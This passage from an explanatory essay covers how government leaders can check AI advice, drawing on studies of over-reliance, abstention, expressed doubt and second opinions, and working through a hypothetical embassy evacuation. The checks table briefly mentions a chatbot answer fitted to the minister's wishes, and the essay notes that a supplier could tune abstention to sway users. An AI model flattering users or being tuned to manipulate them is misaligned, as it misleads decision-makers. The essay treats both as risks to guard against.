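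That side effect could be serious for a leader, because consulting fewer colleagues leaves fewer chances to catch an error. A leader who writes down a first view should therefore leave it out of the AI prompt but show it to an adviser who is free to disagree.

### Explanations and silence

Explaining AI advice has had mixed results in reducing blind trust. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model's estimates of New York apartment prices. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when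 they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. This supports Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer.

An AI system could also decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose it would get 10 of 100 questions wrong and declines to answer 10 of them. Choosing those 10 at random would leave about nine wrong answers, but only four would remain if the 10 included six of its errors.

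Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. Participants who thought they knew a lot about finance accepted more of the advice it did give, while those who thought they knew little tended to accept less. Because the AI withheld advice at random, participants were responding to its selectiveness and not to better advice. This is a little worrying, because a supplier could make a confident minister more receptive by having a system occasionally withhold advice, even if it was no more accurate.

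That experiment used only sound advice, so it can't show whether selective systems also make people accept more wrong advice. It suggests that abstention would help most with leaders who reject good advice, but could backfire with those who already trust AI too much.

A system can also express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. An impersonal phrase such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. For either phrase to reach a minister who reads only a one-page summary, the summary would have to include it.

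### Asking several models

When a question in her academic work is hard, Joanna Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries and trained on different knowledge. She compares this to asking several people from different academic backgrounds. She says she doesn't use generative AI very much in that work. She also warns that leaders must think about espionage. A foreign ministry, for example, can't safely paste a secret cable into a model run by a company in a rival country.

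A second model is more useful the fewer errors it shares with the first. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 10 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 18 questions, which staff can check, and both will be wrong on about one. If they share half of their errors, they will disagree on only 10 and both be wrong on five. Using models with different owners also gives some protection against the kind of tampering that worries Raskin and Garcia.

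Zhuoran Lu and colleagues tested second opinions in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024). When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they sometimes avoided the increase in rejected right recommendations. An office might therefore do better to seek second opinions only on the claims that would change its decision.

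### One evacuation, check by check

Suppose a foreign minister must decide at noon whether to evacuate 200 people from an embassy as rebels approach the capital. An aide asks a chatbot, then writes that the airport will probably stay open for three days, so the embassy can wait for charter flights the next morning. The chatbot took the three-day estimate from an airline notice issued before fighting reached the airport road. The minister wants to wait, because leaving would look like abandoning an ally.

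The times below are invented, but they are plausible for an office that has practised.

| Check | What happens | Delay | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view in writing | Before reading the briefing, the minister notes what would justify waiting | 5 minutes | A standard that shifts to fit the advice |
| Changed prompt | The aide asks again on behalf of a minister who wants to leave tonight | 10 minutes | An answer fitted to the minister's wishes |
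| Second model | The aide asks a model from another supplier | 10 minutes | An error the models don't share |
| Check outside AI | An official phones the embassy about the road | 15 minutes | The outdated notice |
| Second reader | A senior official reads the prompts and results | 15 minutes | A check that nobody did properly |
| Record | The aide saves the chats and notes what the office accepted | 5 minutes | Nothing that day, but perhaps a pattern later |

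These steps take an hour if staff do them one after another. The delay falls to 35 minutes if they change the prompt, consult the second model and phone the embassy at the same time, and finish the record after the decision.

Whether 35 minutes is too long to spend on checks depends on how fast the danger is growing. Suppose the briefing has a 10% chance of containing an error that would strand the convoy, and the full set of checks catches 70% of such errors, reducing the risk by seven percentage points. If each hour of delay adds six points to the chance that the road closes first, 35 minutes adds 3.5 points, and the checks are worth doing. If each hour adds 15 points, the same delay adds almost nine, and the full set does more harm than good.

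The phone call could still be worthwhile. The 15-minute delay loses 3.75 points even at the faster rate, but the call saves five if it catches half of the errors. It is also the only step in the table that brings in new information from the scene, because someone at the embassy can look outside. The changed prompt and the second model might both rely on the same airline notice, and the senior official might find all the paperwork in order.
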